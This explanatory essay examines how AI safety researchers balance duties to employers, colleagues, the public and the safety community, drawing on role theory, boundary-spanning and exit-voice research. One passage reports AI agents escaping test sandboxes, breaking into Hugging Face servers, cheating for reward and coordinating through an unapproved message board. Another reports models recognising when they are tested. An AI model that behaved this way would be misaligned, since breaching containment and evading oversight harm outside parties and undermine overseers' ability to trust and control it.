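# Divided Loyalties of Safety Researchers in Frontier AI Companies

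## Safety researchers in AI companies and the parties they answer to

Safety researchers in AI companies work to find, measure or reduce the dangers of their employer's AI systems. Frontier AI companies, the few firms that develop the most capable general models (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), employ them to test models before release, write safety reports and investigate accidents. Many of these researchers also belong to a safety community of people in companies, universities, charities, governments and independent testing organisations who work on AI risk and regard one another as colleagues. Their employers and their colleagues in this community sometimes want different things.

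Many of these researchers believe the stakes are far higher than in an ordinary workplace conflict. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026) wrote that many of his former colleagues are terrified by the risks of the systems they are building. His former manager, Evan Hubinger, puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%, and Benton insists that Hubinger means it. According to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026), many, but not all, AI researchers share some version of that worry.

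### What the work consists of

Much of the job is testing. Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 (one model in two versions, with stricter and looser safeguards), its staff had to judge how much the model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the release, uses two thresholds. The lower is for models that could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and the higher is for models that could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. The staff concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model had reached only the lower threshold, and Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor.

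Writing a risk report takes judgement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses eight numbered claims to argue that the company's models will not cause a catastrophe through misalignment (goals that diverge from those of the people in charge). It rates strong hidden capabilities as "unlikely" and severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed as "very unlikely". If such misalignment does exist, it rates the company as "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. A company employee has to choose between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". That summer, Anthropic also raised its overall rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", because disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests had left it less certain.

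Alignment research, which tries to make models pursue the goals people intend, is closer to ordinary science. Tomek Korbak worked at OpenAI on chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. People or other programs can check this text for signs of misconduct, and part of Korbak's job was to find out why the reasoning of OpenAI's newest models had become harder to monitor.

In an accident in July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped the isolated environments where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. They reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's investigators reviewed the agents' actions and written reasoning and traced the behaviour to four patterns: cheating for reward, persisting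 with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating through unapproved channels, and adopting goals from one another. The test contained 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board.

The episode also shows why a company needs safety researchers and needs to hear what its staff notice. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who responded to a related security incident on 5 July did not understand what the message board was or why it mattered. OpenAI rebuilt the affected system and resumed testing, and on 11 July agents were running commands on Hugging Face's machines.

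OpenAI trained a model for long-running tasks and let some staff use it. The company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) recounts that the model failed in ways the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, used what it had learned to build new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. Without that work, the company would have had no good way to decide when to resume access.

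Even so, several of OpenAI's safety teams have been short-lived. OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in 2023, pledged it 20% of the company's computing power, and dissolved it in May 2024, according to The Next Web. It dissolved its AGI Readiness team that October and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months.

### The safety community

The people who do this work tend to know one another. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a field that for years argued mostly in private, among researchers, executives and the policymakers they could reach, and that valued long, dense blog posts over the mainstream press. Some of its members work for outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which test companies' models or practices. Others work for government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, or for universities, although Frazier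 (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warned that the companies are drawing professors and students away from campuses.

Safety researchers move both into and out of AI companies. Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research in 2023 and one of the first people to notice that models had begun to recognise when they were being tested. He then moved to OpenAI and worked on closely related questions there. Jasmine Wang interned at OpenAI in 2019, led a team at the UK institute and returned to OpenAI in 2025. Benton left Anthropic in August 2026 and announced that he would join METR. Josh Engels of Google DeepMind was moving into independent safety research at about the same time, as International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) reported.

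Safety researchers' professional ties often predate their current jobs. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni recall that they started a cross-industry paper on monitoring chains of thought before they joined OpenAI. Korbak had previously been at Anthropic.

When OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit research group, to examine the Hugging Face break-in, Korbak served as METR's technical point of contact. The investigators depended heavily on such help. Greenblatt (2026) reported for Redwood in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts and arranged conversations with staff, and that the investigators took no payment. Their agreement with OpenAI limited them to examining how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated, and excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards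 worked. An OpenAI employee talking to METR is therefore dealing with colleagues in the field who are also outsiders and may be told only some things.

### What they owe, and to whom

The duty to the employer has the strongest legal backing. Employees must keep the company's secrets and follow reasonable instructions, and under the American common-law duty of loyalty they must not work against the company's interests while it employs them. The secrets a safety researcher knows include unreleased models and unpatched security holes, some of which would be dangerous in the wrong hands, so confidentiality protects the public as well as the company's profits. OpenAI appealed to this duty when it dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni in October 2026. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported the company's statement that an investigation had found violations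 of clear policies on handling sensitive information. The three maintain that they dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required.

Colleagues have a more personal claim. They need to be able to speak frankly at work without being quoted in the press, and they are affected when someone else's disclosure leads the company to tighten its rules. Benton seems to have written with this in mind. He describes his former colleagues' fears in general terms and names only Hubinger and Jacob Coxon, who had resigned that week, both of whom had already spoken publicly. Korbak and colleagues feared that remaining staff at OpenAI could no longer tell what was allowed, and they asked the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

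Scientists are expected to publish their methods and results so that others can check them. In November 2026, a member of the online forum LessWrong checked Anthropic's safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had found signs in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit that the model took the situation for a test and that this influenced a choice it made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objected that the company gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without an estimate, readers cannot tell how far to trust the reassuring results. If a researcher at Anthropic had one, scientific norms would favour publishing it, but the employment contract would leave the decision to the company.

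Safety researchers also have an obligation to the company's stated mission. Under its founding charter, OpenAI must try to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is good for everyone. The company uses the term for an autonomous system that can do most economically valuable work. Fortune (2024) noted that the company had employed many researchers to work on AGI's dangers from the start. Some staff treat the mission as a personal commitment, and Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that it had been central to their lives.

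Safety researchers also answer to the public, which bears the risk but can see very little of it. Benton objects that a company could lose control of its systems without anyone outside ever knowing, and he wants stricter reporting of accidents and near-misses. He has some grounds for concern. NPR reported that after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, independent researchers found further incidents with runaway agents, which they say the company had known about and kept quiet. An employee who knew of those incidents owed the company confidentiality but, if Benton is right about what the public is entitled to know, also had a reason to want them disclosed.

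### Why both sides can claim the mission

These duties are harder to rank because frontier AI companies have not described themselves as ordinary businesses. OpenAI's declared purpose is to benefit humanity, so a manager and a dissenter can both appeal to it. When safety and profit conflict at a firm that exists to make money, an engineer can say so, and everyone understands that the firm's purpose is profit.

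The manager might reason that the mission requires a company that works well at the frontier of the technology, that such a company has to trust its staff with secrets, and that a researcher who shares too much with outsiders therefore damages the mission. OpenAI used part of this argument when it publicly defended the dismissals, saying that its work depended on "a high degree of trust". The dissenter starts from the same sentence in the charter but reasons that humanity is safer when outside experts can check what the company is doing, so a researcher who helps them is doing what the mission requires. According to ABC News, Balesni drew this distinction between the mission and the business when he said he believed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety above "the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

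OpenAI's mission states a goal but not how to reach it, so its wording cannot settle whether a particular disclosure serves it. Whether humanity gains more from the disclosure than it loses through a weaker or less trusting OpenAI depends on how AI development will go, and well-informed people disagree about that. Executives and the board decide what the company does, and it could hardly function if every employee acted on a private reading of the charter. But if the mission means whatever management says it means, it places no limit on management, and the people who joined because of it relied on very little. The three researchers addressed their protest to OpenAI's own oversight bodies, including its Mission Advisory Council, which makes sense only if they thought managers' decisions could conflict with the company's purpose.

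### Conflicts of interest and plain disagreement

Divided loyalty here means that a person has accepted obligations to two parties and cannot meet both. In a financial conflict of interest, a duty competes with a private gain. A researcher whose shares would fall if a test went badly has a motive to judge the model leniently, but doesn't owe anyone a lenient verdict. In a mere disagreement, the researcher thinks the company is wrong, and can say so and keep working.

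Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic misalignment as "low", but a researcher on the team might have rated it higher. She would have a conflict of interest if she kept quiet because a worse rating might hurt the value of her shares, but not if she simply argued her case internally and lost. If a former teammate who now works at METR and is assessing the same model asked for her real opinion, her duty of discretion to the company would conflict with her duty of candour to the evaluator, and selling her shares would not resolve that conflict.

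These problems have different remedies. Financial conflicts of interest can be addressed by refusing the money, as METR and Redwood did when they declined payment from OpenAI, though they still relied on OpenAI for every transcript. Better evidence can end a disagreement. Divided loyalty requires someone to decide in advance which duty gives way, or to permit the disclosure. Real disputes usually involve all three problems, and outsiders can seldom tell how much each contributes.

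### A field without a licence

Doctors and lawyers need a licence to practise, as do engineers who take responsibility for public works in the United States. A licensing body can withdraw that licence from anyone who breaches the profession's code, whoever their employer is. AI research has no licence and no binding code. Entry is deliberately open, and most of the fellowships and residencies in cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) require neither a PhD nor earlier publications in machine learning. The Association for Computing Machinery, a learned society, publishes a code of ethics that makes an exception to confidentiality for evidence of lawbreaking, but it can discipline only its members, and nobody has to join it to work on AI.

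AI safety researchers do not need a licence to practise, so no board can strike one off for approving a dangerous model. A researcher who refuses an instruction also cannot tell her manager that she would lose the right to practise if she obeyed, as a licensed engineer sometimes can.

There is little direct evidence on how safety researchers handle divided loyalties. Most of it is open letters, company statements and news reports from a few years, many of them from people with a stake in the dispute. Researchers who quietly stayed and coped have left little record. Other professions have worked for much longer inside companies whose products they must judge. Social scientists have surveyed engineers and scientists in industry, studied whistleblowers and run experiments on how loyalty and money bias judgement. Court cases and official inquiries have left detailed records of drug-safety staff,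 and of engineers at the San Francisco Bay Area's BART railway, the rocket-maker Morton Thiokol and Boeing. These people worked on different products under different laws, so the comparison with AI needs care, but the outcomes of many of their cases are known.

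## Theories of conflicting roles and of work across organisational boundaries

Between the late 1950s and the 1990s, social scientists developed several theories about people who answer to more than one party at work. They had in mind professors, industrial scientists, negotiators and purchasing managers, and they disagreed about whether a second loyalty wears people down or makes them more useful. An invented case makes their theories easier to compare.

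A frontier AI company has asked an outside evaluator to report by Friday on why one of the company's agents misbehaved during a test. The evaluator's contact at the company is a safety researcher who once wrote a paper with the evaluator's lead investigator. She sends him a redacted log of the test. He replies that the redactions cover part of the agent's reasoning and asks for the full version. She has read the hidden lines and thinks they would change his conclusion, but they also describe an unannounced model. Her manager has not cleared the full log and is not answering messages.

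### Role theory

In *Organizational Stress* (1964), Robert Kahn and colleagues at the University of Michigan treated a job as a set of other people's expectations. Everyone who depends on how a person does the job belongs to that person's "role set". The researcher's role set includes her manager, the company's lawyers and security staff, her teammates and the investigator. Each expects certain things of her and presses her to do them, by instruction, hint or complaint. She responds to what she thinks they want, which may not be what they meant, and they adjust their expectations after seeing what she does. Daniel Katz and Kahn built this loop into a general theory in *The Social Psychology of Organizations* (1966), which described an organisation as a system of connected roles.

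Members of a researcher's role set often don't know what the others are asking of her, so only she feels all of the pressure at once. Her manager may not know that the report is due on Friday, and the investigator may think the redactions were her own choice.

Role conflict arises when the demands are incompatible. Role theorists sort it by where the demands come from.

| Type of conflict | Where the demands come from | In the log case |
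|---|---|---|
| Intrasender | One person | The manager tells her to cooperate fully and to release nothing without clearance, then ignores her requests for clearance |
| Intersender | Two people in the role set | The investigator wants the full log, and the security staff want no outsider to read about the new model |
| Interrole | Two roles that one person holds | As an employee she owes the company discretion, and as a member of the safety community she owes a colleague candour |
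| Person-role | The role and the person's own values | She thinks it dishonest to let the report go out with a conclusion she believes is wrong |

The types call for different remedies. The manager could end the intrasender conflict with one email. The security staff and the investigator could settle theirs by talking, perhaps agreeing that he may read the hidden lines on a company laptop. The interrole conflict needs a rule about which role takes priority. Person-role conflict is the hardest to resolve. If the manager replies with a firm no, the instructions become consistent, but the researcher's own objection grows stronger. *Person/Role Conflict* (1981), an article in the *Academy of Management Review*, pointed out that researchers had rarely studied this type separately from the others. That is unfortunate, because it seems closest to what worries many safety researchers.

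Kahn and colleagues distinguished role conflict from role ambiguity, which is a lack of information about what the job requires or permits. The researcher may not know whether the evaluator's agreement covers the full log, who can clear it while her manager is away, or what will happen to her if she guesses wrong. Questionnaires measure ambiguity and conflict separately. QIC-WD (2022), a guide for people who manage child-welfare staff, describes a standard questionnaire with six items on ambiguity, such as "I know what my responsibilities are", and eight on conflict, such as "I receive incompatible requests from two or more people". Both ambiguity and conflict are associated with somewhat worse job performance.

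A clear written policy would remove the researcher's ambiguity but could worsen her conflict, because she could no longer tell herself that sending the log might be allowed. Staff would likewise know what is allowed under the rules on outside contacts that Korbak, Wang and Balesni requested from OpenAI, but they would still face conflicting demands.

Kahn and colleagues looked for the causes of role stress in the person, in relations with others and in the organisation. In *Role stress reexamined*, Newton and Keenan later studied all three among young professional engineers. In the log case, an anxious temperament would be a personal cause, a manager who doesn't answer messages an interpersonal one, and a clearance process with a single approver an organisational one. If the company blamed the researcher's temperament, it would overlook the clearance process, which is the cause it could most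 easily fix.

Kahn and colleagues also expected more conflict in jobs that involve outsiders, who do not see the constraints inside the company and are not under its authority. They found that people under strong conflict tended to trust the members of their role set less and withdraw from them. The researcher would then send the investigator shorter replies and try less often to reach her manager. Withdrawing might make her week easier, but neither man would learn what the other wants, so the conflict would last longer.

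All this predicts that she will feel strain, but not which side she will disappoint. Neal Gross, Ward Mason and Alexander McEachern had already addressed that question in *Explorations in Role Analysis* (1958), a study of school superintendents. They argued that people weigh the legitimacy of each demand and the penalty for refusing it, and differ in which they put first. A researcher who cares most about legitimacy, and who thinks the investigator is entitled to the evidence, may send the log. One who thinks mainly about penalties will probably wait for clearance, because the company can dismiss her and the investigator can only complain.

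### Cosmopolitans, locals and scientists in industry

Role theory takes the role set as given, whereas the sociologist Alvin Gouldner asked whose opinion a person cares about. In a study of teachers at a small American college, published in 1957 and 1958, he looked at their loyalty to the college, their commitment to their specialised skills, and whether they looked inside or outside the college for their standards. "Cosmopolitans" had little loyalty to the college, were strongly committed to their skills and looked outside for their standards, while "locals" were the reverse. Gouldner thought an organisation needs both expertise and loyalty but has trouble getting them from the same people.

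A cosmopolitan in the researcher's position would think about how the safety community will judge her when the report turns out to be wrong, while a local would think about her manager's immediate reaction. The cosmopolitan should therefore press harder for the log and be readier to leave if she can't get it, because she would keep her reputation in the field when she changed jobs. The local would lose her standing if she left, because it exists mostly inside the company.

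Glaser (1963) found that highly motivated scientists could be cosmopolitan and local at once, and disputed the idea that these are two kinds of people. Their wish to advance science led to good research and made them willing to take on other work for the organisation, because its goal resembled that of science. On his account, scientists split into cosmopolitans and locals when the two goals conflict.

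If Glaser is right, loyalty to a company and loyalty to a field are separate, and a person can have a lot of both or little of either. A company's decisions would then affect how divided its staff are. Suppose the researcher's company usually gives evaluators what they need. She can please her manager and the investigator with the same work, and nobody has reason to ask which she prefers. If the company then withholds the log to protect a product launch, she has to choose between them, and she may look like a cosmopolitan even though her loyalties have not changed.

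Glaser's findings may not fully apply to frontier AI companies, because his scientists worked for an organisation devoted to basic research, where employer and field both wanted discoveries. A frontier AI company may share the safety community's stated aim but also need revenue and secrecy, which the field as a whole does not.

Industrial research is the closer comparison, and conflicts there were often about control. According to *The Management of Scientific Manpower*, management understands control as limiting what individual employees do so that the firm can reach its objectives. Industrial scientists think proper control leaves room for autonomy, because autonomy is part of being a professional. The manager in the log case may see clearance as routine, while the researcher may see it as being overruled on a technical question by someone who knows less about the test.

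In *Scientists in industry*, Kornhauser (1962) treated control as one area of dispute between scientists and firms, alongside goals, rewards and influence. He gave as much weight to how the two sides accommodate each other as to their conflict. Firms could create a promotion ladder for scientists who did not want to become managers, or put research under people with scientific training who understood both sides. He did not expect the tension to disappear, and thought some of it was useful, because a firm that completely absorbs its scientists loses the independent judgement it hired them for, while scientists with complete freedom may produce nothing the firm can use. His approach would shift attention from the researcher's character to the clearance process, where someone with both technical knowledge and authority could judge whether the hidden lines matter and how much they reveal about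 the new model.

That makes the immediate manager important, but early researchers knew little about managers of scientists. In *Attraction, Autonomy, and Reciprocity in the Scientist–Supervisor Relationship*, Glaser called the evidence meagre. He suspected this was partly because studying how to teach supervisors to handle scientists goes against the value science places on autonomy.

### Boundary spanners and the cycle of distrust

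Other theorists focused more on what the organisation gains from a go-between than on what the go-between feels. A boundary spanner is an employee who links the organisation to outsiders and carries information between them. Howard Aldrich and Diane Herker (1977) divided this work into processing information and representing the organisation. The spanner filters incoming information so that colleagues are not overloaded, and also speaks for the organisation and protects its standing with the people it depends on.

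The researcher both passes information to her manager and represents the company to the investigator. She condenses a dozen of the investigator's emails into one line for her manager, and if she writes "he'd like more detail on the log" instead of "he thinks our redactions hide the cause", her manager will make a worse decision without knowing it. The investigator sees her as acting for the company, so when she stalls, he will conclude that the company is stalling. Representing the company well might therefore mean getting him the log, because an outside report protects the company's standing only as long as readers believe it.

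Michael Tushman and Thomas Scanlan (1981) explained why so few people do this well. Groups that work together develop their own shorthand and assumptions, so information that is obvious in one group can mean nothing in another. A boundary spanner must first obtain and understand the information on one side, then explain it to people on the other side in terms they can use. Many employees know outsiders, but only those who are also well connected inside can complete the second step. OpenAI lacked such a person before the Hugging Face break-in, when one team knew of the agents' message board but the leaders handling a related incident did not grasp its importance.

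On this theory, the researcher is good at her job because she is attached to both sides. She can tell the investigator that an alarming line in the log is only a quirk of the test software, and she can tell her manager which of the investigator's questions are serious. If she drops her outside friends to prove her loyalty, she will have less to bring into the company, and if her colleagues stop trusting her, nobody will act on what she does bring.

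Not every task needs such a person. Tushman and Ralph Katz compared project groups with and without well-connected "gatekeepers" at a single research and development site. *External Communication and Project Performance* reports that gatekeepers served as a link only for projects whose tasks were local, meaning tied to the organisation's own problems and ways of working. When the task was universal, meaning much the same anywhere, projects did best if their members talked to outsiders directly. AI safety has both kinds of work. How to tell whether a model's written reasoning reflects its real reasons is a fairly universal question, so it makes little sense to send all discussion of it through one employee. Interpreting one company's test log is a local task, and an investigator needs help from someone who knows the company.

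J. Stacy Adams (1976) described how distrust can grow around even a good go-between. Someone who negotiates for an organisation spends time with outsiders, learns their point of view and often comes to like them. Colleagues notice the closeness, begin to doubt the go-between's loyalty and watch more carefully. The go-between knows this and tries to look loyal by being stiff and conceding nothing. Outsiders then get less from the relationship and give less back. The poor results seem to confirm the colleagues' doubts, so they watch even more closely.

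In the log case, the cycle could start when someone in security learns about the old co-authored paper. The company then puts a lawyer on every call, and the researcher stops explaining things and reads out approved answers. The investigator, who used to get a candid account of what he could and couldn't see, now writes in his report that the company was unforthcoming. Executives read this and wonder what the researcher told him, even though nobody has leaked anything.

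Monitoring also keeps the employer from getting evidence that might have restored trust. If the researcher behaves well with a lawyer on the line, her employer cannot tell whether she would have behaved well without one. The suspicion Adams describes is sometimes correct, however, because some go-betweens do favour the other side. An employer at the start of the cycle has no easy way to tell which ones do. Checking a sample of the researcher's messages afterwards, under rules she knows in advance, would probably do less damage than supervising every conversation.

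Tight control can also make outsiders trust an employee less. *Free to Be Trusted?* argues that suppliers trust a purchasing manager more when the employer leaves that manager free to interpret the role. It identifies three sources of this freedom: the influence of the purchasing department, the manager's length of service, and a "clan" culture. Suppliers have little reason to rely on a promise that the manager may be unable to keep. Similarly, if our researcher says "I'll get you the log by Friday", the investigator discounts the promise because he knows that she needs someone else's permission. But purchasing managers seldom hold secrets that could endanger the public, so a company has better reasons to limit what a safety researcher can release than what a purchasing manager can offer a supplier.

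### Exit, voice, loyalty and neglect

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman asked more broadly how the people who run an organisation find out that it is getting worse. Members or customers can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change things, which he called voice. Managers notice exit but learn little from it about what is wrong. They learn more from voice, but using it takes effort and may achieve nothing.

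Hirschman thought that easy exit could weaken voice. People who can leave easily never learn to argue effectively, and the members who care most about quality, whose complaints would be the most useful, tend to leave first. Loyalty, by which he meant attachment to the organisation, counteracts this because loyal members put off leaving in the hope of improving things, which gives them a reason to speak up. But managers need not listen to someone who will never leave, so loyalty strengthens voice most when members delay exit while still being able to threaten it.

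A loyal researcher in Hirschman's sense would write to the executives above her manager on Wednesday, warning that the redactions will mislead the investigator and asking for a decision by Thursday. The executives will take her letter seriously if they believe that she cares about the company and might still resign. A less attached colleague might let the report go out without objecting and take another job in the spring.

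Hirschman also saw that some exits are incomplete. Parents who move their child from a public school to a private one still live in a town where the public school educates most people. Similarly, if a safety researcher believes that her employer could cause a catastrophe, resigning does not protect her from it, and she loses whatever influence she had. This is a real reason to stay, but it can also be an excuse, as Hirschman recognised when he discussed American officials who doubted the Vietnam War but kept their posts. He drew on James Thomson, a former official, who described how the administration tamed its dissenters by giving them a recognised role. President Johnson, for example, would greet his aide Bill Moyers as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Everyone knew what the doubter would say and could discount it in advance. A safety researcher who always asks for more disclosure might likewise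 attend every meeting without affecting the outcome.

Psychologists later applied the scheme to unhappy employees and added a fourth response, neglect. Rusbult, Farrell and colleagues (1988), in *Impact of Exchange Variables on Exit, Voice, Loyalty, and Neglect*, defined it as passively letting things get worse, through less effort, lateness, absence or more mistakes. Loyal members argue in Hirschman's account, but Rusbult and colleagues redefined loyalty as waiting quietly and hoping for improvement.

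In their terms, the researcher chooses exit if she applies for a job at the evaluator, and voice if she takes the matter to her manager's boss. She chooses loyalty if she tells the investigator to be patient and trust the company to do the right thing, and neglect if she leaves his email unanswered until Friday has passed. Neglect may be the most worrying response for safety work because nobody would notice it. The report would go out with a mistaken conclusion, and neither the company nor the evaluator would find a broken rule.

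Their scheme classes exit and neglect as destructive, and voice and loyalty as constructive, based only on how each affects the relationship between employee and employer. Voice counts as constructive even though it includes whistleblowing and seeking help from an outside agency, which many employers would call disloyal. A resignation would count as destructive even if it alerted the public to a danger.

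Rusbult and colleagues proposed that the choice between exit, voice, loyalty and neglect depends on how satisfied people were before the trouble began, how much they have invested in the job, and how good their alternatives are. Investment covers anything they would lose by leaving, including years of service, friends at work and unvested pension rights. In one study, 128 psychology students read about an employee whose supervisor had started giving arbitrary and inconsistent instructions, with the employee's circumstances varied between versions. The team also surveyed working employees and ran a laboratory experiment in which satisfaction declined over time. Satisfaction and investment encouraged voice and loyalty and discouraged exit and neglect, and investment promoted voice most among people who were already satisfied. Good alternatives encouraged exit and voice and made people less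 likely to wait quietly, but had no link with neglect.

So the researcher most likely to fight for the log is one who has been happy at the company, has put years into it and has an offer from somewhere else. This could be consistent with Hirschman's fear that easy exit would reduce voice, although the two seem to conflict. A researcher with offers may speak more boldly while she stays, but a company full of such researchers loses them faster. The experiments followed individuals, so they could not have shown the slow loss that worried Hirschman. They also concerned an annoying supervisor, and people may respond differently when they think the public is in danger.

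### Tempered radicals

Hirschman's loyal member stays as long as there is hope of improvement. *Tempered Radicalism and the Politics of Ambivalence and Change* (Meyerson and Scully, 1995) examines people who stay permanently without coming to share the organisation's views. A tempered radical is committed both to an organisation and to a cause or community at odds with the organisation's dominant culture. The evidence came from interviews, conversations, archival reports and the researchers' own reflections.

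Such people keep going because they can tolerate mixed feelings. According to CGO Insights' *Tempered Radicalism*, a briefing for general readers, ambivalence is uncomfortable and people try to escape it, either by leaving or by becoming like everyone else. Those who persist go along with some customs, wait for small openings, find allies who are hiding similar commitments, and make quiet changes where they can.

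One of the briefing's examples is Elsa Jackson, a Jamaican marketing executive at a cosmetics company whose advertisements showed Caribbean women as housekeepers and nannies. She was offended but did not want to seem over-sensitive. She tested her objection on trusted colleagues in another department, who welcomed it, and then took it to the advertising group. The company withdrew several campaigns. In another, Jennifer Donaldson, the only woman at her level in a medical equipment firm, stopped a shouting match by telling her colleagues that she would not waste her time there, which put her complaint about their behaviour in terms of efficiency, a value they already respected.

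A tempered radical would handle the log in much the same way. She might test her argument on a friend in security, then tell her manager that the company will look foolish if the missing lines come out later. She might propose that the investigator read them on a company screen and take no copy, which would give him his evidence and keep the company's secret. If that works, she can suggest doing the same next time, and a one-off favour may become regular practice.

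The briefing acknowledges that the approach has drawbacks. One woman feared that she would lose a promotion if she campaigned for on-site childcare, but that waiting until she was promoted would take too long. People who work hard to become insiders may no longer want to use their position for change once they have it. Glessmer (2025), writing on her blog about the 1995 article, described holding back criticism she wanted to make and feeling that "no matter what I decide to do, it is letting someone down". She still found the idea helpful, partly because it made her more patient with others working for change from inside.

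The examples are weak evidence that the method works, because Jackson and Donaldson both succeeded and there is no count of people who tried the same thing and failed. They could also choose when to act, whereas the researcher has until Friday. Patience seems better suited to changing how a company treats its evaluators over several years than to stopping one bad decision.

Safety researchers at a company that promises to benefit humanity may also have an advantage over Meyerson and Scully's radicals, whose ideals clashed with the culture around them. The researchers can cite the company's promise in their arguments, although their managers can cite it too.

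### Strain or asset

Some of the disagreement among these theories arises because they focus on different parties. Kahn and colleagues looked at the employee who has to meet the demands, while Tushman and Scanlan looked at the organisation that benefits from the connection. A safety researcher's double attachment can put her under strain while giving her employer a much better report. In that case, the employer has little incentive to notice the strain until she resigns.

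The theories conflict more seriously in their advice. Role theory favours clear expectations, which implies that the company should write down exactly what may go to an evaluator. *Free to Be Trusted?* favours discretion, because an evaluator will have little faith in someone who can only follow a list. Tempered radicals may even need some vagueness, because a quiet change is easier to make where no rule forbids it. A company could partly reconcile this advice by stating how much discretion it grants. For instance, it could let the researcher release any log from a finished test on her own judgement, provided that a colleague checks it for weapons information and unreleased models. She would then know what she was allowed to do and could still make the investigator a promise. But she would still need someone else's permission to release the log in this case, and her objection to withholding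 it would be as strong as before.

The theories disagree most fundamentally about whether commitment to an employer competes with commitment to a field. Gouldner's types suggest that few people are strongly committed to both. Glaser's argument implies that such people are common, and do well, wherever the goals of employer and field match. Role theory predicts that they experience stress, particularly when the demands of employer and field begin to diverge. Surveys can test these predictions by measuring the two commitments separately in the same people.

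## Surveys of and interviews with professionals employed by companies

In surveys, professionals who are more attached to their employer tend to be more attached to their field too, which gives little support to the idea that they have a fixed amount of loyalty to divide between the two. Some professionals report incompatible demands. On average, they are less satisfied, more anxious and more inclined to leave than their colleagues, although their supervisors rate their work almost as highly. Most of this evidence comes from managers, engineers, scientists, auditors and teachers. There is much less on AI staff, and very little of that concerns safety researchers.

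### Scoring role conflict

Rizzo, House and Lirtzman published the standard questionnaire on role conflict and role ambiguity in 1970. They tried it on managers and found that answers about conflict and ambiguity formed two separate patterns, so a person could score high on one and low on the other. In McGraw Hill's *Self Exercise*, a ten-statement version for students, "I work with two or more groups who operate quite differently" measures conflict, and "I know exactly what is expected of me" measures ambiguity. People rate each statement from 1 to 7. The scorer reverses the ambiguity ratings, because agreeing with those statements means the job is clear, and adds up each set separately.

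The conflict score measures strain from any source, including but not limited to divided loyalty. The researcher with the redacted log would probably score high, and so would a clerk whose two bosses want the same desk tidied in different ways. The score does not show who is making the demands, how much is at stake, or whether the person thinks one of the demands is wrong.

People may also adjust their answers to look good. *An Analysis of Role Conflict and Ambiguity Scales* tested for this bias in five samples totaling 540 people and found it in answers about role ambiguity but not in answers about role conflict. A possible reason is that admitting you don't know what your job is can look incompetent, while complaining that other people want contradictory things doesn't.

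### What goes with a high score

By the early 1980s there were nearly two hundred studies using such measures, and reviewers disagreed about what they showed overall. *A Meta-analysis and Conceptual Critique of Research on Role Ambiguity* (Jackson and Schuler, 1985) averaged the correlations from 96 articles, giving larger samples more weight. It then corrected the averages for imprecise questionnaires, which make relationships look weaker than they are. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that two scores have no straight-line relationship. The corrected figures for some of the paper's 29 variables were as follows.

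| | Role conflict | Role ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| General job satisfaction | −.48 | −.46 |
| Tension or anxiety | .43 | .47 |
| Commitment | −.36 | −.41 |
| Inclination to leave | .34 | .29 |
| Performance as others rate it | −.11 | −.12 |
| Performance as people rate their own | −.03 | −.37 |
| Formal rules and procedures | −.11 | −.49 |

A correlation of .34 is noticeable but leaves many exceptions. If both scores followed a bell curve, about 61 of every 100 employees with above-average role conflict would also be more inclined than average to leave, compared with about 39 of every 100 with below-average conflict. The unadjusted correlation was only .21, so a manager who used questionnaire scores to predict resignations would often be wrong.

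Surprisingly, others rated the performance of people under strong role conflict hardly any lower, and the three samples with objective measures of performance showed essentially no correlation (.02). Tubre and Collins (2000), in *Jackson and Schuler (1985) revisited*, later pooled the performance studies again and found correlations with performance of −.07 for role conflict and −.21 for role ambiguity. An employer who judges staff by their output would therefore have trouble noticing that some of them are experiencing role conflict.

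The findings on formal rules are relevant to the advice to write everything down. People in workplaces with more rules were much clearer about their jobs but reported only slightly less conflict, a difference that could have been due to chance. Role theory predicts this pattern. Considerate supervisors (−.42) and a say in decisions (−.37) were more closely associated with low conflict. However, only nine samples covered rules, and their results varied a lot, so they don't show that rules about outside contacts never help.

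Most of these studies measured all their variables at the same time. Role conflict may make people want to leave, but people who already want to leave may also notice contradictory instructions that a happier colleague would ignore. Pooling more such studies does not solve this problem.

A much larger analysis, published in the *Journal of Vocational Behavior* in 2026, covered 515 studies from 1964 to 2024, according to People Matters' *Journal of vocational behaviour report*. It compared role conflict and ambiguity with overload (having more work than one can manage). Ambiguity was the most harmful overall and was strongly linked to poor performance. Role conflict had the closest link to burnout, psychological distress and the intention to leave. If frontier AI companies follow the same pattern, clearer instructions should help safety researchers do their jobs, but may be less effective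 at retaining those who face conflicting demands.

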